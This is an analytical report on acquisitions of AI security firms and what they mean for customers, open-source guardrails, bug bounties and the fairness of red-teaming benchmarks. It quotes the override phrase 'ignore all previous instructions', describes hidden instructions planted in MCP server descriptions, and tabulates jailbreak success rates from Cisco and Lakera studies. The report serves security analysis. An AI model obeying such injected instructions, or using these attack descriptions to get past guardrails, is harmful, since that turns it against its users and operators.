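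Existing customers have a short time to ask for commitments, because the companies being bought remain independent and can sign or renew contracts in their own names only until the deals close. A Fiddler customer could try to get a written commitment that the product will be sold on its own for the next few years. Fiddler might hesitate to give one without CrowdStrike's agreement, because sale agreements often restrict unusual new contracts before closing.

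### The second sale

A customer who accepts one change of vendor may soon face another. SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* reports that SPLX, founded in 2023, sold automated red teaming, guardrails and software that finds the AI tools a company uses. Zscaler, a cloud security company, announced its purchase of SPLX on 3 November 2025. It planned to add these tools to the service that checks its customers' connections to applications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025).

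On 23 November 2026, CrowdStrike and Zscaler announced that CrowdStrike had agreed to buy Zscaler (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion*). If the deal closes, Zscaler's shareholders will receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each Zscaler share, and CrowdStrike plans to offer Zscaler's AI security products as part of Falcon.

SPLX's customers face another change of owner even though Zscaler is a large vendor, serving half of the Fortune 500 by CrowdStrike's count. Unlike the first sale, the second leaves the buyer with overlapping products. SPLX overlaps with Dreadnode in red teaming, and its guardrail overlaps with that of Pangea, which CrowdStrike already owns. CrowdStrike could keep the duplicates, merge them or retire one of each pair. It has more reason to retire a tool than Zscaler had, because it will have a replacement ready.

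Customers forced to switch red-teaming tools would have to spend time setting up the new one, and would also have trouble comparing its results with the old one's. Each tool uses its own attacks and its own rules for deciding whether an attack worked. Suppose a bank's old tool finds 40 weaknesses in its chatbot in one month, and the new tool finds 25 the next. The chatbot may not be any safer, because the new tool may have tried fewer of the attacks that work on it. The bank would have to run both tools for a while to know how their results compare, which it can do only if the old one is still available.

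Zscaler's assurances about SPLX may also be less reliable under CrowdStrike. Existing contracts should continue, since CrowdStrike is buying the whole company. But press-release statements about future products usually aren't contract terms, and CrowdStrike didn't make these. Even a change-of-control clause may not help a customer if it covers only a sale of the company named in the contract, not a sale of its parent.

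Some customers may benefit. CrowdStrike and Zscaler already share more than 2,000 customers and have built 16 connections between their products, so those customers may find the combined platform simpler to run. About 8,000 other Zscaler customers don't use CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike says they will be able to add its products through a Falcon Flex contract. That is attractive for customers who want those products, but customers may also face pressure to switch to the new contract.

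Gonzales (2026), in *CrowdStrike Agrees to Buy Zscaler for $43.9 Billion*, points customers to their upcoming renewals, when they will have to choose between a long contract and a short one. A long renewal signed before the deal closes would fix the current price and terms for longer, but would also commit the customer to a tool that CrowdStrike might stop improving. A short one would make it easier to leave, but the next offer might be worse. A customer who uses SPLX mainly for red teaming has good reason to prefer the short renewal, at least until CrowdStrike decides between SPLX's tool and Dreadnode's.

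## What happens to the free software, games and datasets after a security company buys?

Results are mixed for seven free projects that security companies have bought or agreed to buy. LLM Guard no longer gets updates, and the huntr bug bounty has closed its main programme. ModelScan and Agent Scan still get new versions, and the game Gandalf is still online. It is too early to judge Portkey's gateway and Dreadnode's public challenges.

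Free tools reach people who will never sign a contract with a security vendor. A student studying prompt injection, a charity with a chatbot or a small safety group can install LLM Guard in a few minutes, while the guardrail in Check Point's price list starts at $74,000 a year. These users can't demand notice, a refund or a fix from the owner, whereas a paying customer has a subscription with an end date and perhaps a change-of-control clause. There are many such users. Cloudsmith's *llm-guard* recorded 59,827 downloads a week seven months after LLM Guard's last release, although automated systems that reinstall the package account for some of these.

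The first table covers the four projects that people run on their own computers. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| | LLM Guard | ModelScan | Agent Scan | Portkey's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Licence** | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Open source, terms unconfirmed |
| **Owner** | Palo Alto Networks since July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks since July 2025 | Snyk since June 2025 | Palo Alto Networks since May 2026 |
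| **Last known release before the sale closed** | 0.3.16, 19 May 2025 | 0.8.5, by early April 2025 | – | Code opened 31 March 2026 |
| **Latest known release** | 0.3.16, 19 May 2025 | 0.8.8, by May 2026 | 0.5.16, August 2026 | – |
| **Year before the sale** | At least one release, but no code changes from about November 2024 to February 2025 | 0.8.1 to 0.8.5 between September 2024 and early April 2025 | Project began on 7 April 2025 | – |
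| **Year after the sale** | No releases, last update 15 December 2025 | At least two releases | 86 tagged versions in total by April 2026 | – |
| **Archived, renamed or behind a login** | Archived 9 July 2026 | No sign of any by May 2026 | Renamed in early 2026, scans needed a Snyk account by May 2026 | Becoming Prisma AIRS AI Gateway, May 2026 |

The other three are hosted, so the public has no copy to fall back on.

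| | huntr | Gandalf | Crucible (Dreadnode's challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | Palo Alto Networks since July 2025 | Check Point since October 2025 | Dreadnode, sale to CrowdStrike pending in November 2026 |
| **What it offered before the sale** | Payment for flaws found in open-source AI software | A free browser game | Free hacking puzzles |
| **Latest observation** | Open-source programme closed to new reports 30 June 2026, model-file programme still open | Online in July 2026 | More than 65 challenges listed in May 2026 |
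| **Login** | Contributors accept Palo Alto Networks' terms, June 2026 | A journalist started playing straight from a browser, May 2026 | Personal key already required in February 2025 |

### LLM Guard stopped and ModelScan continued

Both tools belonged to Protect AI before the sale. LLM Guard is a guardrail that checks messages going into a model with 15 scanners and the replies with 20. It works with any company's model and sends no data outside the user's own systems, according to Cankurt in *LLM Guard*. The repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to Ben in *LLM Guard Is Archived*. Anyone can still install the package, but Protect AI no longer accepts changes or answers bug reports. DEV.co, a software directory, counted 37 open issues that month.

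The sale may not have caused the slowdown Ben describes after the acquisition. RepositoryStats' *protectai / llm-guard* shows that in February 2025, two months before Palo Alto Networks announced the purchase, nobody had changed the code for three months. The final release came out after the announcement but before the deal closed. The project's GitHub stars still rose from 1,378 in February 2025 to about 3,200 in October 2026.

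ModelScan, which checks model files for hidden code, fared better under the same owner. *Modelscan*, a page from Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, lists version 0.8.1 in September 2024 and, in a later copy, 0.8.5 the following April. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026) dates version 0.8.7 to 10 September 2025, seven weeks after the sale closed, and version 0.8.8 was out by May 2026. Releases have slowed but continued.

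Palo Alto Networks hasn't explained the difference. One possible reason is that ModelScan helps sell a paid product. Protect AI's *ModelScan* refers users to Guardian, the company's commercial scanner, for its latest scanners and support for more kinds of model. LLM Guard was closer to a free substitute for the guardrail in Prisma AIRS, which would give Palo Alto Networks a reason to neglect it, but two projects are too few to establish a motive.

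### How a guardrail ages while its code still works

Suppose a clinic runs LLM Guard on a chatbot that answers patients' questions. To check for prompt injection, LLM Guard passes each message to a small language model that Protect AI trained to classify text as injection or not. LLM Guard blocks the message if the model's score exceeds a limit. The clinic has both the program and the model on its own computer, so both would keep working if Protect AI disappeared.

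A message containing a well-known phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" gets a high score and is blocked. A year later, attackers have found a way to hide instructions that looks nothing like the training examples. The model gives the new attack a low score, and the chatbot receives it. The clinic sees no error message and its logs record the attack as harmless, so this failure is harder to notice than a Python update breaking the program, which somebody would have spotted the same day.

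The training data can make a large difference to how many attacks a detector catches. Protect AI says it tested the second version of this detector on more than 20,000 injections kept out of training. Hugging Face's *NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1* reports that after an outsider trained that detector further on another public collection of attacks, the share of attacks it caught in a set of 116 test messages rose from 36.7% to 81.7%. Those percentages work out to 22 and 49 of 60 attacks, with no false alarms before the extra training and one after.

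This test doesn't measure ageing directly. The retrained detector had an advantage because it had been trained on messages from the same collection, and the original may have missed attacks because they were unusual, not because they were new. The test does show that two copies of a guardrail with identical code can give very different protection. Cankurt reports that Protect AI has stopped maintaining both the detection models and the code, so the company is unlikely to release a retrained version.

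Other parts of LLM Guard also become outdated but are easier to repair. Its secrets scanner detects passwords and API keys partly by their format. When a company introduces a new kind of key, the old scanner may miss it, but a programmer who knows the format can add it. Retraining the injection detector, by contrast, takes a large supply of recent attacks, which most small users don't have.

### What an open-source licence protects

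The Apache 2.0 licence gives users much the same freedom as the MIT licence, and its copyright permission is explicitly irrevocable. The MIT licence doesn't include that word, but a new owner can't realistically recall thousands of copies that people already have. If Palo Alto Networks deleted LLM Guard's repository, anyone with a copy could publish it again.

The owner can still release the next version under stricter terms, or release nothing. Both licences provide the software "as is", without a warranty, and neither requires anyone to fix faults. Permission to copy a program also doesn't include a right to the services it contacts, the data its owner collects or the work of the staff who keep it up to date.

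A trained model falls somewhere between code and a service. Users who downloaded the file in time can keep a copy, subject to the licence it came with. But many programs fetch the file from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, when someone installs them. If the owner removed the file, existing installations would probably keep working and new ones would fail. A group that depends on such a tool should save the model as well as the code.

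### LLM Guard has a maintained fork

LLM Guard had 468 forks on GitHub by October 2026, and at least one became a separate project. *LLM Guard Rails*, a page on PyPI, the main download site for Python packages, describes an "actively maintained fork". This fork had reached version 0.3.18 by June 2026, before the original repository closed.

The fork's maintainer lists several useful repairs, including updates for two security flaws in software that LLM Guard relies on, support for newer versions of Python, and a fix for a bug in the prompt-injection scanner. The maintainer also added a scanner with more than ten patterns for attacks on agents, and a way to load detection models from a local copy. The list doesn't include a retrained injection detector, so a user who switches to the fork gets safer and more compatible code, but probably the same ageing model.

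The project page uses "we" throughout, but the code comes from one person's GitHub account. As with any small fork, the maintainer may lose interest. Companies also have to decide whether to trust a stranger's package with every message their customers send. They can read the code, but few small companies have someone who can review it properly.

Ben advises most companies against maintaining a private fork of LLM Guard, because it needs staff who can keep reviewing and repairing the code. He works for Grepture, which sells a replacement, so he has a reason to make forking sound difficult, but a fork that nobody maintains is no better than the archived original. Cankurt recommends two maintained open-source alternatives, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI. Switching to either still takes work. Ben suggests that users first list the scanners they run, because most need only about four of the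 35.

### Agent Scan needs a Snyk account

Invariant Labs, an AI security research firm, made a scanner for add-ons to AI agents. Many of these are MCP servers, programs that connect an agent to outside tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A malicious server's description might present it as a calculator but contain a hidden instruction to send it private files. The scanner looks for such instructions before the agent reads them. Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers, bought the firm to add protection for agents to its platform, according to MSP Channel's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs*.

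Development continued after the sale. The project, still called mcp-scan in late January 2026, had become Snyk Agent Scan by early April. The open-source index ecosyste.ms recorded a code change on 26 August and nearly 3,000 stars, about twice as many as in January. Snyk released updates often, moving from version 0.5.4 in May to 0.5.16 in August, according to Homebrew's *snyk-agent-scan*.

Outsiders have less control over it, though. Snyk accepts bug reports and suggestions but not code from other people. Users also need a Snyk account and an API token to scan anything. On 22 May 2026, GearScope's *Snyk Agent Scan* tested the program without a token. The program listed the agent parts on the reviewer's machine but did not check them for vulnerabilities. Snyk issues the token, so this version of the requirement must date from after the sale.

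The need for a token suggests that part of the analysis happens on Snyk's computers. If so, the Apache licence protects less than it seems to, because outsiders could copy the program that finds and lists the parts but would have to build their own service to judge them. LLM Guard has the opposite problem. Anyone can run it without an account, but nobody at the original company updates it.

### huntr replaced its main bug bounty with competitions

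A bug bounty pays outsiders to report security flaws. The site huntr.dev, founded in 2020, ran one for open-source software and had a network of more than 10,000 researchers. DEVOPSdigest's *Protect AI Acquires huntr and Launches Bug Bounty Platform* (2023) reports that in 2022 the site ranked fifth in the world among organisations that assign CVE numbers, the standard labels for publicly known flaws. Protect AI bought huntr.dev in August 2023 and narrowed the bounty to AI software. Palo Alto Networks later acquired the site with the rest of Protect AI.

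Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and locked the programme on 31 July. It said it would process as many waiting reports as it could, but would pay nothing for any it didn't reach and would keep those private. Researchers and software maintainers could see their old reports until 30 August, with no guarantee of access after October. They had less protection than Humanloop's customers, who had contracts.

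The deadline was probably hard on some researchers. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* complains that researchers wait weeks or months for a decision on a report. Someone who submitted a real flaw in late June had about a month before the lock, so a normal delay could have cost them the payment.

Huntr has replaced the bounty with timed competitions, which it planned to launch on 12 June 2026. Contestants try to trick a practice agent, such as a mock stockbroker's assistant, into doing something its rules forbid. Software detects successful attacks immediately, and the highest-ranked contestants win cash. Huntr argues that this is fairer to researchers and spares the volunteers who maintain open-source projects from sorting through reports. That work is a real burden, and some maintainers may be glad to stop doing it.

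A flaw reported through the old programme could lead to a repair and a public warning for everyone who used the software, but a winning prompt against a practice agent is mainly useful to the company that runs the competition. Huntr says its new purpose is to help strengthen the defences in Prisma AIRS, and it hasn't promised in its announcement or FAQ to publish the winning attacks. It advised maintainers to move to services such as GitHub Security Advisories, which handles private reports but doesn't pay the people who send them.

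Huntr kept its bounty for flaws in model-file formats and promised ample notice before changing it. The programme is also useful to Huntr's owner, Palo Alto Networks, which sells a scanner for such files.

### Gandalf and its 45 million prompts

Gandalf is a game made by the startup Lakera in which the player tries to persuade a language model to reveal a password. The first level has almost no defences, and each later level adds more. In ITWeb Brainstorm's *Duelling with Gandalf the gatekeeper* (2026), the journalist beat the first level by just asking for the password. At the second level, the model had been told to keep it secret.

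Lakera still offered its game, Gandalf, in July 2026, nine months after Check Point completed its purchase of the company. Check Point has good reason to keep the game going because it advertises Check Point's security products. Check Point's community website was inviting members to play in May. Each attempt also shows how a person tries to manipulate a model, which is the kind of data a guardrail's detector needs. CyberSecTools, a directory that now lists the game as "Check Point Gandalf", reports more than 45 million prompts from over a million players.

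Check Point controls that collection, and playing the free game gives no one a right to it. Outsiders have some of Lakera's attack data, though. The detector test on Hugging Face used 1,000 examples labelled "Lakera CTF". A combination of detectors that included the retrained one caught 76.6% of the attacks among them. Lakera also used attacks from a version of the game to build b3, a benchmark for comparing models. If Check Point closed the game or stopped sharing data, researchers could keep the copies they had, but those copies would become outdated in the same way as LLM Guard's detector.

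### Portkey and Dreadnode

Portkey's gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they use. The New Stack's *Portkey open-sources its AI gateway after processing 2 trillion tokens a day* (2026) reported the release of its code on 31 March 2026. Thirty days later, Palo Alto Networks announced that it was buying the company. Because the release came first, users can keep the published version under the terms Portkey chose while it was independent.

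The sale had closed by 29 May, when Palo Alto Networks' *Securing and Governing AI Agents At Scale Through A Unified AI Gateway* (2026) announced that Portkey's technology would become part of Prisma AIRS. According to Tetrate, a competitor, Palo Alto Networks promised to support existing and new Portkey customers. That promise doesn't cover people who use only the free code. When the deal was announced, Doolpa's *Palo Alto Networks to Acquire Portkey AI Gateway* (2026) noted that the buyer had made no public commitment about the open-source repository. A gateway can keep working without recognising new attacks, but someone has to update it when a model maker changes its API.

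Dreadnode's free challenges are on a site called Crucible, which the company's *Welcome to Crucible* describes as a place to practise attacking AI systems. A player sends requests to a model and tries to make it reveal hidden text, called a flag. Players already needed a free account key by February 2025, before the sale, so the sale didn't introduce the login requirement.

CrowdStrike is paying $95 million for Dreadnode, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by Otto. It wants Dreadnode's commercial testing software and may have little use for a second set of public challenges. CrowdStrike ran its own $100,000 competition, *Agents of Chaos*, from 31 August to 29 September 2026. A one-month contest is a poor substitute for Crucible, where students can practise all year. Crucible's challenges run on Dreadnode's computers, so players who want to keep their solutions and notes should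 save them before the deal closes.

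## Can a tool still judge AI models fairly under its new owner?

A tool can still produce fair results whether an AI lab or a cybersecurity company owns it, but a lab has more reason to tilt them because it sells some of the models being compared. A cybersecurity company gains more from making every model look dangerous than from making one look best. Researchers at Cisco and Lakera have published unflattering results about well-known models since the acquisitions. But a team working for either kind of owner may not count as independent when a law or code calls for an outside assessor.

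### The case for distrust

The worry about a new owner has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Customers use the tool to decide which model to buy.
2. The owner makes more money from some results than from others.
3. The owner can change the tests, the default settings or what gets published.
4. Customers should therefore trust the results less than they did before the sale.

The conclusion holds even if nobody is cheating. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in one of the parties should step down even if she would rule fairly, because nobody else could tell whether her ruling was fair.

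Customers do use test results to choose AI models. Promptfoo is built to compare models, and *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) advises businesses to get attack-test results before they approve one. This is less true of guardrails and agent monitors, which judge messages and actions rather than whole models.

OpenAI, Promptfoo's new owner, earns money when a customer picks one of its models over Claude. OpenAI says it also plans to use Promptfoo's technology to help customers of its agent platform meet compliance requirements. A company could then show a regulator a clean report on an OpenAI agent, produced by OpenAI's own tool. OpenAI does have a reason to test its models honestly, since it wants to find their faults before attackers do. But it can do that in private, and it has less reason to publish what it finds.

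Cisco sells a guardrail for use with other companies' models, so it gains if customers believe that no model is safe without protection. It gains little if GPT beats Claude. Tests biased by this interest may make every model look less safe without changing the ranking. If two models fail 5% and 10% of ordinary attacks, and a harsher set of tests doubles both rates, the customer still picks the safer model but may buy a guardrail it didn't need.

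### How an owner could tilt a comparison without faking anything

An owner can change which model wins by choosing the type of test. Conley and Chang of Cisco tested 15 closed models with single-turn attacks, which send one hostile message, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker keeps talking and adapts to the replies. The two methods gave opposite results for two of the models.

| Model | Single-turn attacks that worked | Multi-turn attacks that worked |
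|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Amazon's Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

An owner who wanted GPT-5.4 to win could make the single-turn test the default, and every number in the report would be true.

Settings matter as much. Conley and Chang report that multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast worked 88.30% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on. A tool that tested a competitor's model with reasoning off by default could double the model's measured failure rate.

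The mix of attacks can also favour the owner. Suppose the owner's model and a competitor's each fail 100 of 1,000 attacks. The owner then adds 500 attacks of a kind it has already trained its own model to resist. Its model fails none of the new ones and the competitor's fails 50, so the failure rates are now 6.7% and 10%. This could happen without bad intent, because staff naturally write tests for the weaknesses they have been working on.

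A lab can also train its models on the tests, so testers often keep their best attacks secret. If a lab owns the tester, it's the only lab that can see those attacks. A cybersecurity company that makes no models can't train on them.

### What open tests can settle

The usual reply is that anyone can inspect open tests and run them locally, which is a good answer to the simpler worries about Promptfoo. If someone changed the code to grade Claude more strictly than GPT, outsiders could see the change. Customers who write their own test cases are safer still, because the owner doesn't choose the questions.

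But if OpenAI's staff found a weakness in a GPT model and didn't add an attack for it to the library, outsiders couldn't tell from the public code. Some of Promptfoo's attacks also appear to depend on a model that the company hosts, which outsiders can't examine the way they can examine the code. Complete openness has a drawback too, because every lab can train on a public attack until it no longer reveals differences between models.

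Open code doesn't guarantee that the owner's staff can publish, either. Users can publish what they find using Promptfoo, but OpenAI decides what its own employees release. All of this concerns OpenAI's power and motive to interfere, and isn't evidence that it has done so.

### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

People who defend cybersecurity companies as owners argue that these companies have no flagship chatbot to protect. Cisco's publications since it bought Robust Intelligence are a good test of that argument.

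In early 2025, a few months after the sale closed, researchers from the startup worked with academics at the University of Pennsylvania to test R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and ran a program that automatically searched for a way to make the model comply with each one. Software detected refusals, and people helped verify the successful attacks. The assessment cost less than $50, according to Cisco. Cisco (2025), a product brochure, charts the results for all six models.

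| Model | Attack success rate | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 96% | 48 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 86% | 43 |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 32 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 18 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 26% | 13 |

American companies' models also did poorly in the tests, but Cisco described them more kindly. It called R1's results "alarming" and contrasted them with the "partial resistance" of other leading models, although R1 did worse than Llama by only two requests. One reader commented that Llama and GPT-4o hadn't done much better, and another accused Cisco of pandering to big companies.

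Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have weakened R1's safety. The experiment couldn't show this, because it didn't compare versions of R1 trained differently. The post recommended that businesses use third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells, and the brochure reused the chart to promote AI Defense. Cisco's commercial interest shows in how it presented the results, but readers can correct the impression using the same chart.

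### Cisco's tests of open-weight and closed models

Cisco followed with two larger studies. The earlier one, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), tested eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model received 1,024 single-turn attacks. The study also used longer conversations, in which one model played the attacker and another judged whether the attack had worked.

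| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average success rate rose from 13% for single-turn attacks to 64% for multi-turn ones. OpenAI, which made gpt-oss-20b, had reported that the model refused between 96.0% and 98.2% of jailbreak attempts. The researchers considered this roughly consistent with their own single-turn result for the model.

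Chang and colleagues claim that multi-turn attacks were two to ten times as successful as single-turn ones. Their own figures range from 1.7 times for Gemma to 8.5 times for Phi-4, so they rounded up at both ends. This small exaggeration makes the danger look greater, as one would expect from a company that sells protection. The researchers ran the tests with AI Validation, part of Cisco's AI Defense product, and recommend that businesses consider "advanced AI security solutions". They also warn that the judging model may have made mistakes and that repeating the tests might give different results.

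In the study of closed models, published in May 2026, Conley and Chang tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in all, about 466 per model. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off did worst in the multi-turn tests, followed by Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 73.35%. Anthropic's five models ranged from 11.16% to 16.20%.

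Amazon's Nova Micro had the highest single-turn rate in the study, 64.91%. Cisco published this bad result even though Amazon sells Cisco's AI Defense in its online store.

Cisco acknowledges that its rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because it chose some of the prompts for their past success against models. It also tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product would normally have. Small differences in rank mean little. With 466 attacks, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and probably more, because several attacks came from each conversation. This evidence therefore doesn't justify choosing Claude Opus 4.5, at 11.16%, over GPT-5.4 Mini, at 12.18%.

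Before the sale, Robust Intelligence's researchers published Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated jailbreaking method. Cisco presents the R1 test as an advance on that work, so the team kept studying the same problem. But none of the six researchers named in the R1 post is an author of either later study. The later studies are therefore better evidence of what Cisco lets its staff publish than of what happened to the startup's team. Readers also can't tell from published work whether Cisco withheld any results.

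### Lakera's b3 benchmark

Lakera's researchers published b3 in October 2025, the same month Check Point completed its purchase of Lakera. They probably designed it while Lakera was independent, but the current version of the paper includes models released after the sale closed, such as GPT-5.1. One author's contact address is at Check Point.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares the models inside AI agents without building every agent in full. It uses "threat snapshots", each of which records a single moment in an agent's work. A snapshot contains everything the model can see at that moment, the place where an attacker could insert text, and a rule for scoring how far the attack succeeds. One snapshot might show a coding assistant about to read a file that an attacker has altered. The benchmark has 30 snapshots, covering 10 applications with three levels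 of defence each.

The attacks came from a version of the Gandalf game. In a trial, 947 people made 194,331 different attacks on the snapshots, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers tried the successful ones on all seven models used in the game and kept the 210 that worked best on average.

To score a model, they sent each of 21 attacks five times to each of 30 snapshots, for 3,150 attempts. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better, then averaged the five attempts for each attack, the attacks within each snapshot, and finally the snapshots. Of the 34 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning enabled was the most secure, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, also with reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 0.34 and beat GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Larger models were not consistently safer than smaller ones, but reasoning usually helped.

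Check Point has no obvious reason to want Claude to come first. The researchers used seven models to find the strongest attacks, and two of them were older Claude models, which may have counted slightly against Anthropic. The ranking stayed stable when they tried other ways of selecting attacks. Two of the seven authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also hosts the public code.

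Outsiders still can't reproduce the ranking exactly, because Bazinska and colleagues withheld the 210 strongest attacks to limit misuse and make it harder for model makers to train for the test. The published attacks are much weaker, with an average score of 0.18 against 0.56 for the secret ones. To check the ranking with equally strong attacks, outsiders must collect their own or get Lakera's from Check Point. This arrangement works as long as the owner of the secret attacks doesn't sell a model that those attacks could help train.

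The researchers tested no outside guardrails, including Lakera's own, because they wanted to compare the models themselves. That is a sensible design, but it means the benchmark can reveal weaknesses in OpenAI's or Google's models but not in Check Point's products.

The work continued research from before the sale. *Gandalf the Red*, an earlier paper by Lakera's team, proposed weighing a defence's security against how much it hinders ordinary users. Four people worked on both b3 and that paper, so at least some of the research group kept working together until around the time of the sale.

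### Security companies that make their own models

It is becoming less reassuring that cybersecurity companies have no flagship chatbot, because CrowdStrike now has AI models of its own. It introduced SafeMind, a set of security models, in September 2026. It also opened an AI lab (Riley, 2026, *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab*). SafeMind combines models for attack and defence, according to *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* (Alspach, 2026).

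CrowdStrike now has an interest in how customers compare SafeMind with models from labs, at least for security work. Suppose a bank is choosing between SafeMind and Claude for an agent to investigate suspicious logins. If it tests both with Dreadnode's tool after CrowdStrike buys Dreadnode, CrowdStrike will own both the test and one of the products being tested. OpenAI has the same conflict with Promptfoo, but in a broader market.

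The tests may also improve the owner's model. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) quotes George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, as saying that what Dreadnode's software learns "will make SafeMind's model even stronger". Dreadnode's team is to join CrowdStrike's Cyber Superintelligence Lab. Kurtz's remark doesn't make clear whether CrowdStrike would learn from customers' tests or only from its own. Either way, SafeMind's model could be trained on attacks that were not in competing models' training, and then do well when Dreadnode's tool tests it.

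Another new CrowdStrike service creates a conflict of interest, even though it doesn't compare models. It uses SafeMind's attack model, Red Tempest, to find routes into a customer's systems. CrowdStrike then proposes fixes, and Red Tempest attacks again to check that they worked. Repeating the same attack is a reasonable first check, but a weakness that Red Tempest can't find will go unnoticed both times, and CrowdStrike benefits if the second test shows that its fixes worked.

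Partnerships create similar but weaker conflicts of interest. Alspach (2026) reports in *Open Models, Harnesses Key To Making AI-Powered Security ‘Sustainable’* that CrowdStrike built SafeMind with Nvidia's open Nemotron models. A published weakness in Nemotron would embarrass Nvidia and might also affect SafeMind. Alspach also describes the cost to security vendors of relying heavily on premium frontier models. A vendor that relies on them has to keep its supplier happy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both cut off products after a change of owner. The vendor's staff could hesitate over a harsh report even if the lab never threatened anyone.

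These ties don't make all security companies as conflicted as labs. SafeMind is a specialist product, and CrowdStrike gains little if a tester ranks one customer-service model above another. The Dreadnode deal hadn't closed when Kurtz spoke, so the conflict he described didn't exist yet.

### A testing tool is not an auditor

A testing tool is software that puts a customer's questions to a model, and the customer decides what to do with the answers. An auditor is an outside person or organisation that examines a company, usually with access to internal documents, and issues a judgement under its own name. Using a testing tool such as Promptfoo doesn't make someone an auditor, though an auditor might use one. Two sets of rules for outside assessors of frontier models use different tests of independence.

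| | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law, with audits from 2028 | Voluntary |
| **What outsiders assess** | Whether the lab met its safety-framework and reporting duties | Severe risks from the model |
| **Test of independence** | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | The evaluator doesn't depend on the lab and reaches its own conclusions |
| **Promptfoo's team assessing OpenAI** | Barred | Barred |
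| **Promptfoo's team assessing another lab** | Unclear | Possible on paper |
| **A security company's team** | Depends on its ties to the lab | Depends on its ties to the lab |

### The Illinois audit rule

California, Illinois and New York are the three states with similar frontier AI laws, and only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit rule in the Illinois law, SB 315, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

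The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks, and to follow it. An auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied, assesses its internal controls and signs a report. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The audit does not rank models, so a lab could pass with a model that does badly on b3, as long as the lab met its duties under the Act.

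A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety. Researchers from Promptfoo or Robust Intelligence could help meet that requirement, though auditors also need to know auditing standards.

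Promptfoo's team can't audit OpenAI, because OpenAI owns Promptfoo. It is less clear whether the team could audit Anthropic. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so the phrase may cover OpenAI's potential gain from a competitor's failure, or only something like a shareholding. The question may never arise, because developers choose their own auditors. Auditors can see unredacted safety documents, which Anthropic is very unlikely to give to OpenAI's staff.

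A team at Cisco or Check Point has a better chance of qualifying as an auditor, but it would be disqualified if its employer owned shares in the lab or the lab owned shares in its employer. The ban doesn't make clear whether ordinary business between the two companies, such as buying the lab's models or selling it a guardrail, counts as a financial interest. It also mentions the auditor but not the auditor's parent company. If a separate subsidiary of Check Point did the audits, lawyers could argue about whether a stake held by Check Point itself would disqualify the subsidiary.

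The Act is less strict with individuals than with audit firms. Its ban on financial interests is written for the firm, while the audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the work. If an engineer left Promptfoo with OpenAI shares, joined an audit firm and worked on an audit of OpenAI, the firm would have to disclose the conflict.

The Illinois General Assembly also requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how much outside evaluators were involved. The financial-interest ban doesn't apply to these assessments. A security company barred from auditing a lab by its financial ties could therefore still test the lab's models, and the lab could mention the company's involvement in a public report.

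### The EU code's rule for evaluators

The EU code gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its safety chapter covers risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Labs that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their models for these risks, in addition to their own tests.

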